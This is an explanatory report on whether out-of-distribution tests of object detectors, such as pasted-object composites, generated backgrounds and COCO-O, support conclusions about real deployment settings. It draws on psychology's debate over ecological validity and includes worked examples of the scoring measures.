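# Ecological validity of out-of-distribution evaluation for object detectors

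## What detectors do, how they are scored, and what ecological validity means

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds objects of given kinds in an image and marks where each one is. Ecologists run detectors on camera-trap photographs, farmers use them to count livestock, and driver-assistance systems use them to locate pedestrians. Developers train a detector on images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and named them. The standard test uses new images from the same collection as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses images from a different source, such as photographs from a new region, sketches, computer-generated scenes, or composites made by cutting an object out of one picture and placing it on a background from another.

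Many of these images look nothing like what the detector will meet in use. Ecological validity is the extent to which results on them still support conclusions about performance in the deployment setting, which includes the places, cameras, objects and conditions the detector will be used with and how often each occurs. The term comes from psychology, where its meaning has shifted and researchers still disagree about it.

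### Boxes, labels and average precision

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence. The box is a rectangle around the object. The class is a name such as "cow", usually from a fixed list, though some newer detectors accept any name as text. The confidence is a number between 0 and 1 used to rank the detections. It is not necessarily the probability that a detection is right. For example, far fewer than 80% of the detections with a confidence of 0.8 may be right.

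To score a detector, an evaluator compares each box it outputs with the labels, which are boxes that people drew. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a label is 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and a detected box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detected box matches the label under the common threshold of 0.5 but not under a stricter threshold of 0.75.

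Suppose a farm has cameras over its pasture, and a detector returns five detections on a small test set that contains four labelled cows. The evaluator goes through the detections from highest to lowest confidence and matches each to at most one unused label. Any detection left unmatched is a false alarm, including a second box on the same cow.

| Detection | Confidence | Best overlap | Result at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
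|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.88, cow 1 | match | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| B | 0.80 | none (a boulder) | false alarm | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.67, cow 2 | match | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70, cow 1 again | false alarm | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.55, cow 3 | match | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Precision is the share of detections that match a label. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Both depend on where the list stops, so each row of the table gives one point on a curve of precision against recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve. By the usual convention, the precision at each level of recall is the highest precision at that level or any higher one, which smooths the curve. Here that gives 1 for the first quarter of the recall axis, 0.67 for the second, 0.60 for the third, and 0 for the last, since the detector never finds the fourth cow. AP is then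 0.25 × (1 + 0.67 + 0.60 + 0), or 0.57. With the criterion at 0.75, the detections are the same but only A still matches, so AP drops to 0.25.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision (AP) over all classes. COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, has long been the standard test. Its mAP is also averaged over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

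AP summarises the detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a farm uses only one. Suppose the farm discards every detection with a confidence below 0.5. Detections A to D remain, giving a recall of 0.50 and two false alarms. If poorer light at dusk halved every confidence but left the boxes unchanged, AP would still be 0.57, because it uses confidence only to rank the detections and their order would be the same. Recall at the farm's threshold would fall to zero, because the highest confidence would be 0.475. Conversely, losing only detection E would lower AP from 0.57 to 0.42 without affecting the farm's results, because the farm already discards E.

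Real changes are less regular than a uniform halving. If the light fails on only some of the cameras, the ranking of detections pooled over the whole test set changes, and so does AP. But no fixed rule converts a loss of AP into a loss of recall at a chosen threshold, so anyone who needs the loss of recall has to measure it.

Precision, unlike recall, also depends on how often the object appears. For example, a detector might find 80% of cows and raise a false alarm in 2% of frames. On 1,000 test frames, half of them showing one cow each, it finds 400 cows and raises 20 false alarms, for a precision of 95%. On a remote camera where only 10 frames in 1,000 show a cow, it finds 8 and still raises 20 false alarms, so precision falls to 29%. The definition of a deployment setting therefore has to include frequencies as well as a list of conditions.

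### Out of which distribution?

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means drawn from a different distribution than some reference, which has to be specified and is usually the training data. If a detector trained on COCO is installed on the farm, the farm's infrared night frames are OOD relative to COCO's training images but ordinary for the farm. COCO's own test images are ordinary relative to its training images but OOD relative to the farm. A cow pasted onto the surface of the moon is OOD relative to both. Calling a test "OOD" in the usual sense therefore indicates that it differs from the training data, but not how far it is from the deployment setting, which is the distance that matters for ecological validity. Two sets can also contain the same kinds of frame and differ only in how often each kind appears, for example if one has far more frames taken at dusk.

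The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers two different problems. In the first, the classes are familiar, but the object's appearance or context has changed. Context is everything in the image other than the object, including background, other objects, position, scale and lighting. For a cow on a beach, the right output is still a box with the class "cow". In the second, the image contains a class that the detector never learned. If a detector that knows only cattle is shown a camel in a pasture, the right output is no "cow" box, or perhaps a warning that something unfamiliar is present. Much of the literature on "OOD detection" concerns this second problem, and "detection" there means flagging an unfamiliar input, with no boxes required. Missing a cow and reporting a camel as a cow call for different remedies, so a test score that combines the two errors is hard to interpret. The rest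 of the discussion concerns the first problem.

### Brunswik's two ideas

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a sensory cue and the property of the environment it points to (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020, *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*). People and animals perceive distant objects only through such cues, which are fallible.

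The idea also applies to detectors. Grass, for example, can be a cue for cows. If grass fills the background in 400 of 500 frames with a cow and in 100 of 500 frames without one on one farm, the correlation between grass and cow there is 0.6. On a second farm, where half the frames of each kind show grass and half show concrete, the correlation is zero. Ecological validity in this first sense is a property of a cue in a particular environment, not of an experiment.

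Brunswik's second idea, representative design, was about experiments, and he set it out most fully in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). The psychologist Kenneth Hammond, his chief advocate, reduces it in *Representative Design* (1998) to the rule that one may generalize only to the circumstances or objects one has sampled. Psychologists already applied this rule to the people in their experiments but not to the situations they put those people in, which Brunswik called a double standard. In Hammond's example, an investigator studying how well people judge the character of others would recruit fifty to several hundred judges, have them all assess a single person, and then report on how well people judge people in general.

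A detector test can make the same mistake. Ten thousand frames from three cameras are a large sample of frames, but they sample only three places.

In a passage reproduced by the Brunswik Society (2022), Brunswik also points out that a representative sample of situations includes the occasional major failures along with the successes, so ordinary sampling statistics can extend the overall success rate to the whole environment. A hand-picked set of hard cases does not support that inference. Hammond later ran a study using representative sampling, which Science News describes in *A Maverick Reclaimed*. He showed 21 highway engineers videotapes shot from a car on 40 different highways, asked them to judge how safe each road was, and compared their answers with accident statistics. The engineers were generally accurate, and because the study sampled 40 highways, it supports a conclusion about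 roads as well as engineers.

Experimental psychologists raised two objections, and similar ones arise in computer vision. The first was that nobody can sample situations. Hammond replied that recordings and simulation were making this steadily easier, and that the investigator must first say which environmental variables matter, since a sample of "mazes" or "scenes" in general has no meaning. The second was that many experimenters don't want to generalize beyond the laboratory and only want to test a hypothesis under the conditions it requires. Hammond considered this disagreement an impasse and asked only that authors and editors make clear which position they hold.

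### How the term came to mean realism

In the 1970s psychologists began to use "ecological validity" to mean how closely an experiment resembles everyday life, or how likely its results are to hold there. The best-known example is Ulric Neisser's 1978 address to memory researchers. According to Kvavilashvili and Ellis in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, Neisser argued that laboratory memory research lacked ecological validity because it tested people with lists of unrelated words and digits, which have few counterparts in daily life, and its findings were therefore unlikely to transfer.

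Hammond called the new usage a corruption because it took in the idea of representative design but dropped the sampling that gave the idea its force. Holleman and colleagues make the more practical complaint that researchers rarely say what they mean by the term or how they judged a study against it. They cite a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike had studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened with a latch. T. Wesley Mills objected that a cat in a small enclosure could not act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming anything concretely wrong with them.

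Thorndike's answer is a good standard for detector tests. An objection to a test picture of a cow on a beach should give a reason that someone can check, such as that no camera on the farm faces a beach, or that the cut-out has a hard edge not found in any camera frame. Calling the picture "unrealistic" without such a reason is Mills's kind of objection.

Engineers also use the term "ecological validity" vaguely. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, examined 118 publications of the engineering society IEEE with the term in the title or abstract. In 81 of them, the body of the paper either never used the term (44) or used it without a definition (37). Among the rest, some used it to mean realistic conditions and others to mean results that generalize. Pinson and colleagues want to retire the term, arguing that it lets writers go from a fact about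 the method (the conditions look realistic) to a claim about the outcome (the results will transfer) without evidence.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accepts the change of meaning, noting that ideas evolve and that departing from an original usage is not in itself a fault. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the later sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and defends both senses, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. Preserving Brunswik's original usage seems a weak reason to give up a familiar term. The objection that the term is vague is much stronger, and to address it Holleman and colleagues propose specifying the context of interest instead of talking about the "real world".

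For detectors, that context is the deployment setting, and ecological validity will mean how far a test result supports conclusions about performance there. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in nearly the same way for language models, calling a benchmark ecologically valid when it meaningfully represents the deployment setting. The definition here is about the conclusions a test supports, and it leaves open whether the test must resemble the deployment setting to support them. Under this definition, the same test can have high ecological validity for a dairy farm in Denmark and almost none for a ranch in Arizona.

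Resemblance and transfer do not always occur together. Kvavilashvili and Ellis treat them as two components, representativeness and generalizability, and give more weight to the second. Their best example begins in 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus found that relearning a forgotten list of nonsense syllables takes fewer repetitions than learning it the first time. A century later, other researchers found the same saving with the forgotten names of celebrities. The syllables were about as artificial as test material can be, yet the result generalized, which nobody could have known without the later study.

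Kvavilashvili and Ellis also describe a case where laboratory and everyday results seemed to conflict because of how they were scored. People were better at recalling things freely than at recognizing them in everyday settings, but worse in laboratories. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith traced the conflict to two differences in procedure. Laboratory studies had counted how much people remembered, while everyday studies had counted how much of what they reported was correct. Recognition tests had also forced people to choose an answer, while recall tests let them hold back. With those differences under control, the everyday pattern appeared in the laboratory too. A team that compares AP on a benchmark with recall at a threshold in the field could be confused in the same way.

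In computer vision, the looser sense of ecological validity often amounts to "varied and authentic". Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *KonIQ-10k*, built a set of 10,073 photographs for training programs that rate image quality, and described it as ecologically valid because it represents a wide range of photographs such as those on the Internet. They started from about ten million images and deliberately kept real blur and real camera faults. They also sampled the images to spread them evenly over eight indicators, because the values found in the wild are badly unbalanced. Even sampling is sensible for training, but it discards the natural frequencies that Brunswik's kind of sampling is meant to preserve, so an average score on such a set does not estimate the average score on Internet photographs.

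### Other kinds of validity, and three views of a good test

Ecological validity is easily confused with internal, construct and external validity. Pinson and colleagues recommend defining internal validity as freedom from flaws in the structure of the study itself. A test of backgrounds lacks it if pasting leaves an outline around the cows in the new scenes and the cows in the original scenes have none. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test claims to measure. A "background robustness" score has little construct validity if it mostly reflects how small the pasted cows are. External validity is the extent to which results from one context hold in another. A drop in recall found on ten Welsh farms has it if a similar drop appears on farms in Kenya. This report uses "ecological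 validity" to mean external validity for a context specified in advance.

Evidence for any of these is often missing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, but only 17.1% drew at least some of their test items at random from a defined range of tasks. Detector benchmarks may do better or worse, but the people who build them are at least as tempted to collect whatever images are at hand.

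Hammond described an impasse between experimenters who want to generalize and those who want to test a hypothesis. People who test detectors are similarly divided, into three groups. Some hold that an unrealistic image is a good test image whenever it isolates a cause of failure, much as the psychologist Douglas Mook argued in defence of artificial experiments. Others trust natural shifts, meaning unaltered photographs collected under other conditions, and look for effective robustness, which is performance under the shift beyond what a detector's score on the standard test would predict. A third group holds that a test supports claims about a deployment setting only when its images come from that setting, in the proportions in which they occur there.

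## The case for unrealistic test images

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the cows in photographs of pastures and 60% of the cows in photographs of beaches. The detector may have learned to rely on grass, but people may also photograph cows on beaches from farther away or against the light, and the cows may be of other breeds or lying down. Any of these could explain the 30-point drop. More beach photographs would not show which one did, because they would differ from the pasture photographs in all the same ways at once.

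Edited images can show whether the background causes the detector's trouble with the beach photographs. A researcher can cut 100 cows out of the pasture photographs, paste each onto a picture of sand at the same size and position, and run the detector again. Breed, pose, distance and the light on the animal are identical in both sets, so each cow serves as its own control. If the detector finds 90 of the cows on grass and 65 on sand, the new background caused the loss, unless the pasting did, which a section below discusses. If it finds 88 on sand, most of the trouble with the beach photographs has another cause. This comparison is valid even if no farm camera ever records an image like these composites.

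### What can happen and what usually happens

Mook defended such experiments in general in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He sided with the experimenters in Hammond's impasse who do not aim to generalize beyond the laboratory. They use a theory to predict what people will do in a particular laboratory set-up, then test the prediction. An artificial finding can also be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does.

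For a detector, the theory might be that it recognizes a cow by the cow alone. If so, its output should stay the same when everything else in the image changes, and one clean counterexample refutes the theory. The counterexample can be unrealistic, because the theory covers all images. But if a developer claims only that the detector works in any scene that will occur on the farm, its failure to detect a cow on the moon does not refute that claim.

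In *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, Chow (1987) goes further than Mook and argues that resemblance to everyday life can make a test worse. Suppose someone finds a freeway wet and concludes that it rained, when somebody might have washed the road instead. Wet streets in the next town look a lot like the wet freeway, but they hardly help settle the question, because somebody could have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a freeway, yet they are better evidence of rain because road washing explains them much less well. Similarly, more beach photographs hardly help explain a detector's failures, since every rival explanation predicts trouble with them. The image of a cow pasted onto sand is less realistic but can help distinguish between those explanations.

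Chow's example from psychology is Saul Sternberg's 1969 study of memory. People memorized one, two or four digits and then said whether a further digit was among them. If they compare it with all the memorized digits at once, their response time should not depend on the number of digits. If they check the digits one by one and stop at a match, the time should rise with the number of digits, half as steeply when the digit was in the set as when it was not. If they always check the whole set, both times should rise equally steeply. The task is unlike anything in daily life, but it distinguishes between three theories that observations of everyday remembering would not.

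Chow also holds that a difference between two situations is not in itself a reason to doubt that a theory applies to both; the theory must imply that the difference matters. This is harder to accept for detectors. Sternberg's theories were precise enough to predict the slope of a line, but the claim that a detector relies on background seldom predicts which backgrounds will cause trouble or how much, so it gives little guidance about which differences are safe to ignore.

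### The same dispute in the study of vision

Neuroscientists have argued over a similar choice of images. To find out what neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to, they traditionally showed animals bars, points of light and striped patterns. By 2005 some were using photographs and films of natural scenes instead. Rust and Movshon's *In praise of artifice* (2005) objected that features of natural images occur together in complicated and poorly understood ways. If the images that make a neuron fire share a feature, that feature may have driven the neuron, or it may only accompany the one that did. The beach photographs pose the same problem.

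Rust and Movshon also argued from the history of vision research. The standard models of visual neurons in the 1980s passed an image through one or two filters and converted the result into a firing rate. Researchers later found five components missing from these models, including extra filters, adjustments for brightness and contrast, and suppression by patterns outside the area a neuron responds to. They found all five using synthetic stimuli rather than natural images.

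Felsen and Dan (2005) took the other side in a companion piece in the same issue, *A natural approach to studying vision*. They pointed out that most ideas about sensory processing had come from experiments with simple stimuli, noted growing doubts that such stimuli were enough to explain what an animal does in real life, and called natural stimuli vital.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Rust and Dan were both among the co-authors of *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which held that researchers can claim to understand the system once they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. Rust and Movshon would judge a finished model on natural scenes, and they accept natural images for first explorations of brain areas whose circuitry is unknown. They object to using natural images to work out the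 mechanism, and when a model fails on natural scenes, they would return to artificial stimuli to find out why.

Later work gives them some support. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a vision model that needed a correction before it could reproduce basic facts about masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Artificial stimuli revealed the problem, and the corrected model remained competitive on a large collection of natural images. The argument continued years later at a Vision Sciences Society symposium where Movshon spoke. The symposium's programme, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, notes that the vast majority of experiments still use very artificial stimuli and tasks, although realistic ones have become much easier to make.

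This suggests using edited images to find out why a detector fails and unaltered ones to check the explanation. Detectors are also much easier to experiment on than neurons, because a tester can show the same trained network a million variants of one picture without changing the network.

### Five ways to change a background

The common constructions differ in what they hold fixed, and so in what a failure can reveal.

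| Construction | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background | the object, its size and its position | one colour, or noise, replaces everything else |
| Random natural backgrounds | the object | a photograph picked at random replaces the scene |
| Object moved within its scene | the object, camera, light and other objects | the object's position and its neighbours |
| Object transplanted between scenes | the object, and the receiving scene apart from what the object covers | the combination of object and scene |
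| Generated background | the object, its size and its position | an image generator paints a new scene around it |

A plain background tests whether a detector can find an object without its usual surroundings. But a cow on flat grey is itself unlike almost anything in the training images. If the detector misses the cow, it may have relied on the pasture, or the unfamiliar grey may have caused the error.

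Pasting cows onto random natural backgrounds avoids a flat grey background, and with enough scenes a tester can compare, say, grass with sand while keeping the cows the same. But other things vary along with the kind of scene. The pasted cow may float above the ground, or be lit from the left in a scene lit from the right. Moving a cow within its own photograph largely avoids these problems because the camera and light stay the same, but it can test only the surroundings in that photograph.

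Transplanting an object into an image can test how a detector handles the rest of the scene as well as the pasted object. If the detector stops detecting a tractor after a cow is pasted on the other side of a farmyard, something other than the tractor's appearance has affected the result.

Generated backgrounds offer the widest choice of scene and usually blend best with the object, but the generator may alter the object too. Testers can check for this by blanking out the background and seeing whether the object is still as recognizable. LANCE, which edits photographs to match a changed text description, fails this check. With backgrounds blanked, seven image classifiers (programs that name the main object in a picture without locating it) recognized 84.4% of objects from the original photographs but only 71.6% of the same objects after LANCE's edits. So some of the drop in accuracy on LANCE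 images comes from damage to the objects.

### The Elephant in the Room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph along its labelled outline and pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room. One of the strongest detectors of the time missed the elephant at several of these places and labelled it a chair at another. The elephant also caused the detector to miss a cup and a book in the room and to label a chair as a couch.

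An elephant in a living room is an extreme case, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also paired photographs and objects at random, leaving out objects too large to move around or too small to recognize without their context. They tested five detectors, with mAP on COCO between 21 and 43, and saw similar changes in the strong and weak detectors.

To measure how often this happened, they took 29 images and moved a pasted object across each in steps of 5 pixels. At every position they compared the detector's boxes with its boxes for the unedited photograph, pairing boxes of the same class so that the total overlap was as large as possible. The matching score is

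$$S = \frac{\text{sum of the overlaps of the paired boxes}}{\max(n - 1,\; n_0)}$$

where $n_0$ is the number of detections in the original image and $n$ the number in the edited one. Subtracting 1 allows for the detection of the pasted object itself. If the detector finds four objects in the original, and finds the same four with the same boxes after the edit, $S$ is 1. If it loses one of the four and the other boxes stay put, $S$ is 3/4.

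The percentage of positions at which the pasted object altered the detection of the original objects depends on the threshold and on which positions count:

| Positions counted | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 75.6 |
| All, ignoring changes of class | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 51.3 |
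| Pasted object covers no original object | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 22.4 |

The 20.6% for all positions at a threshold of 0.5 is less alarming than it looks, because it includes cases where the elephant stands in front of an object such as a cup, and failing to report a hidden cup is not an error. In the 4.5% for positions where the elephant covers nothing, the original objects are still in full view. That is enough to refute the idea that these detectors judge each object only by its own patch of the image, and even 1% would have been enough.

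The 4.5% is harder to interpret as a rate, partly because the paper defines the threshold in two ways. In the text, a position counts as altered when $S$ falls below the threshold. In the caption to the results, the threshold is the overlap two boxes need to match, and altering any one of the original objects is enough. Losing one object out of four would count under the caption's definition but not under the text's, because $S$ would be 0.75, above the threshold of 0.5. The score also measures only whether the output changed, so a position would count as altered even if the pasted object corrected one of the detector's mistakes.

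Rosenfeld and colleagues offer six possible explanations, which may overlap:

- The pasted object may partly hide others, which detectors have long found difficult.
- The edited images may be unlike the training images, for example because cutting leaves abrupt edges.
- Detectors shrink the image step by step as they process it, so moving an object by a few pixels can change the result.
- Detectors may have learned which objects belong together, and few training images contain both an elephant and a book.
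- When several boxes overlap, a detector keeps the most confident one and discards the rest, a step called non-maximum suppression. If the pasted object removes the strongest box, a box that it had suppressed can reappear, with knock-on effects farther away.
- The features that a detector uses to classify an object come from a whole rectangle and its surroundings, so they mix the object with whatever is near it. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this feature interference and suspect that it is the root of most of the other effects.

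They tested two of these possible causes further. To see whether unfamiliar combinations of objects caused the errors, they copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, so that no new kind of object entered the scene. Errors still appeared. For instance, the detector labelled the foot of one copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television.

To examine feature interference, they took a picture in which another detector, YOLOv3, labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the detected box made no difference. Blacking out the rest of the box as well, so that only the cat remained, changed the label to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". Each edit removes or adds one possible influence, which is not possible with unaltered cat photographs. Black and noise backgrounds also produced different labels,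 so plain backgrounds are less neutral than they seem. However, a single example cannot show that interference explains most of the failures in the other images.

All these results describe detectors from 2018. They don't indicate how often a current detector would make the same mistakes.

### Backgrounds painted by a generator

Six years later, *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used image generators instead of pasting. One program outlines the object and another writes a caption for the photograph. A diffusion model, which produces images from text by gradually removing noise, then repaints everything outside the outline. Researchers can change the background by editing the text.

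To test detectors, Malik and colleagues hand-picked 1,127 photographs from COCO's validation set in which objects are clearly divided from the background. The resulting collection, COCO-DC, includes four new versions of each photograph. The generator made the first from the photograph's own caption, which should give a similar scene. It made the second from a description of a vividly coloured background and the third from a description of a heavily textured one. For the fourth, adversarial version, the program searched for a background that would disturb a classifier's internal features as much as possible.

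The table gives results for DETR, a widely used detector, and the average for seven classifiers that had to name the largest object in the same images. Average recall is COCO's measure of how many objects a detector finds with no confidence threshold.

| Background | DETR, AP | DETR, average recall | Classifiers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 81 | 87.2 |
| From the caption | 53 | 76 | 85.7 |
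| Coloured | 52 | 73 | 66.7 |
| Textured | 52 | 71 | 64.0 |
| Adversarial | 42 | 62 | 58.7 |

The AP of a second detector, Mask R-CNN, fell from 58.0 on the original images to 48.1 on coloured backgrounds, 45.8 on textured ones and 37.1 on adversarial ones.

Malik and colleagues conclude that detectors withstand changes of background better than classifiers do, and suggest that this is because detectors learn about objects in their surroundings during training. They base the comparison largely on looking at examples, and their numbers only partly support the conclusion. On coloured backgrounds, DETR lost 20% of its original AP and Mask R-CNN 17%, while the classifiers lost 24% of their accuracy. The gap was similar on textured backgrounds. On adversarial backgrounds, however, the detectors lost slightly more than the classifiers (about 35% against 33%), even though those backgrounds were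 generated to fool a classifier. On backgrounds painted from the caption, DETR lost 18% and the classifiers only 2%. Even the favourable comparisons are rough, because AP and accuracy are different measures and naming the largest object is easier than finding every object.

The drop on caption backgrounds is odd, because those scenes should be the closest to the originals. One possible reason is that a generator given the caption "cows in a field" may add extra cows. Those cows would be unlabelled, so correct detections of them would count as false alarms and lower the detector's AP. Another test by Malik and colleagues, on ImageNet photographs, makes this plausible. They blanked out the objects and had classifiers guess the class from the background alone. The classifiers were right for 20.1% of the original backgrounds, 24.6% of those generated from captions and 6.3% of the coloured ones,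 so the caption backgrounds contained more clues to the object than the real ones did.

Malik and colleagues inspected the hardest errors on coloured backgrounds and found confusing patterns more often than stray objects, but this does not explain the results on caption backgrounds. Extra cows might not explain the whole drop in AP either. DETR's average recall also fell, from 81 to 76, and AP falls further if the detector still finds the objects but ranks them below its false alarms.

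Malik and colleagues describe two other ways the object fails to stay fixed. The generator may extend a small object into the new background, and a textured background may camouflage the object. They widened the outlines slightly to reduce both problems, but this kept a thin rim of the original scene.

### Probes, and what they cannot measure

In the review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes TNO and FOI call the use of artificial images for testing a "probe". A tester varies one factor, such as weather, blur or background, keeps the others fixed, and attributes any change in performance to that factor. Artificial images can also show rare or dangerous situations that appear too seldom in real test sets to measure. According to the review, researchers have explored this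 use much less than training on synthetic images.

Varying one factor at a time misses failures that occur only when factors are combined. A detector may work at dusk and on sand but fail on sand at dusk. Testing every combination soon requires many tests, since ten factors with two settings each give 1,024 combinations.

Hofmeijer and colleagues also warn that conclusions from synthetic tests depend on how faithful and representative the simulation is. One clean example is still enough to show that a detector can miss a cup because of an elephant across the room, but estimating how often it will miss cups requires knowing how often such scenes occur. In a set of composites, that frequency depends on what the maker chooses to paste and where. The percentages in *The Elephant in the Room* weight every grid position equally, so an elephant near the ceiling counts as much as one on the floor.

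Suppose a farm's detector finds 80% of cows on grass in composite images and 50% of the same cows on concrete, and that this difference carries over exactly to real frames. The weakness lowers overall recall by 0.3 percentage points if 1% of the farm's cows stand on concrete, and by 15 points if half of them do. The composites are the same in both cases, so the farm can tell which case applies only by counting the cows on concrete in its own frames.

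## The case for unaltered photographs from changed conditions

Composites can test a detector only on changes that someone thought of in advance, such as cows standing on concrete. A farm may not foresee that over the next year it will install a camera that compresses images more heavily, a spider will build a web across a lens, or calves will start lying half hidden behind a feed trough. Photographs taken under the new conditions include all of these changes, in the combinations in which they occur, even if nobody has noticed them.

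The best argument for testing on natural shifts is that a detector may withstand every change on a list and still fail under changes the list omits. People who make this argument can accept that a composite image isolates a cause of failure.

Some of the best evidence for testing on unaltered photographs comes from a shift that nobody designed. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used to train and test image classifiers. Years after its release, other researchers built a second test set, ImageNetV2, to reproduce the first. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared the accuracy of 78 ordinary classifiers on the two sets, and every one did worse on the second. People do about equally well on both, so the sets differ in some way that affects classifiers but has little effect on people.

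### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers that withstand edited images also withstand natural shifts, so they needed a measure of robustness that did not simply reward the more accurate classifier. In their example, one classifier has an accuracy of 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift, while a second has 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate under the shift, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Its one-point lead may come from its 10-point lead on the standard test rather than from greater robustness.

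The usual drop in accuracy can depend on how accurate a classifier is to begin with, so comparing the drops is not quite enough either. Suppose a shift halves the odds that an ordinary classifier is right. A classifier with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. One with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The first loses 13 points and the second only 8, though the shift halved the odds for both.

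Effective robustness allows for this by comparing each classifier with what ordinary classifiers of the same standard accuracy achieve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ is the baseline that converts the first into a prediction of the second. With the halved odds as the baseline, the two classifiers compare as follows:

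| Classifier | Standard test | Under shift | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| Second | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline, a straight line, to the log-odds of accuracy for the 78 ordinary classifiers. On ImageNetV2 the line fitted almost perfectly. A new network design that raised accuracy on ImageNet usually raised it on ImageNetV2 by about the amount the line predicted, so the gain was not evidence of any special robustness.

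A farm choosing between the two classifiers for the shifted conditions should still pick the second, because its accuracy there is one percentage point higher. Effective robustness helps a researcher judge whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general. A method can have high effective robustness even if it lowers accuracy under the shift, as long as accuracy falls less than the baseline predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under the shift when the method is added to a given classifier.

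### Little transfer from edited images

The full study covered 204 classifiers and 213 test conditions. The edited images included noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, heavy compression, artistic styles, and adversarial examples, which contain small changes computed to cause errors. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and video frames.

Several training methods gave classifiers high effective robustness on the edited images but little or none on the natural ones. Among classifiers that used a robustness method or extra training data, robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05.

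There were exceptions. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples were on average 6.7 points above the baseline on one set of video frames, in a test for errors among nearly identical frames. But those built on ResNet-50, a common network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the same network without adversarial training. A method that trains on heavily distorted images also helped on ImageNet-R, a collection of sculptures, paintings and other renditions. Results on some single edits, such as changes in brightness, predicted the natural results better than the average over all corruptions did.

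Training on much more data helped most consistently, but the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, one of the most accurate classifiers lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 predicted by the baseline. Another classifier, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the baseline.

These results come from classifiers dating from 2020 or earlier. A separate section discusses later evidence on whether artificial tests predict performance in use. The results are also weak evidence about composites, because the study's edits alter the pixels of a whole image and never move an object to a new scene. The correlations compare classifiers with one another, so they can be near zero even if every classifier that fails on blurred test images also fails on blurred photographs.

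### COCO-O

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to detectors in *COCO-O*. They rejected edited images because editing can hardly change an object's pose or shape and leaves traces that natural images lack. Instead, they searched the Internet for pairs of words such as "cartoon" and "dog". Most results showed a single large object in the middle of the picture, so they added more objects to the searches, as in "cartoon", "dog" and "car", to find busier scenes. They also controlled the number of images from each search to keep the classes balanced. The test set has 6,782 images with 26,624 labelled objects from COCO's 80 classes.

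Mao and colleagues divide the images into six domains, chosen to range from nearly complete detail, in photographs of rain, snow and fog, to bare line drawings. The table gives the mAP of DETR and the long-established Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO.

| Test images | Number | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 961 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| Painting | 954 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Handmade objects, such as toys and origami | 961 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
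| Cartoon | 1,996 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Tattoo | 918 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Sketch | 992 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Mean of the six domains | | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| Standard COCO test | | 37.4 | 42.0 |

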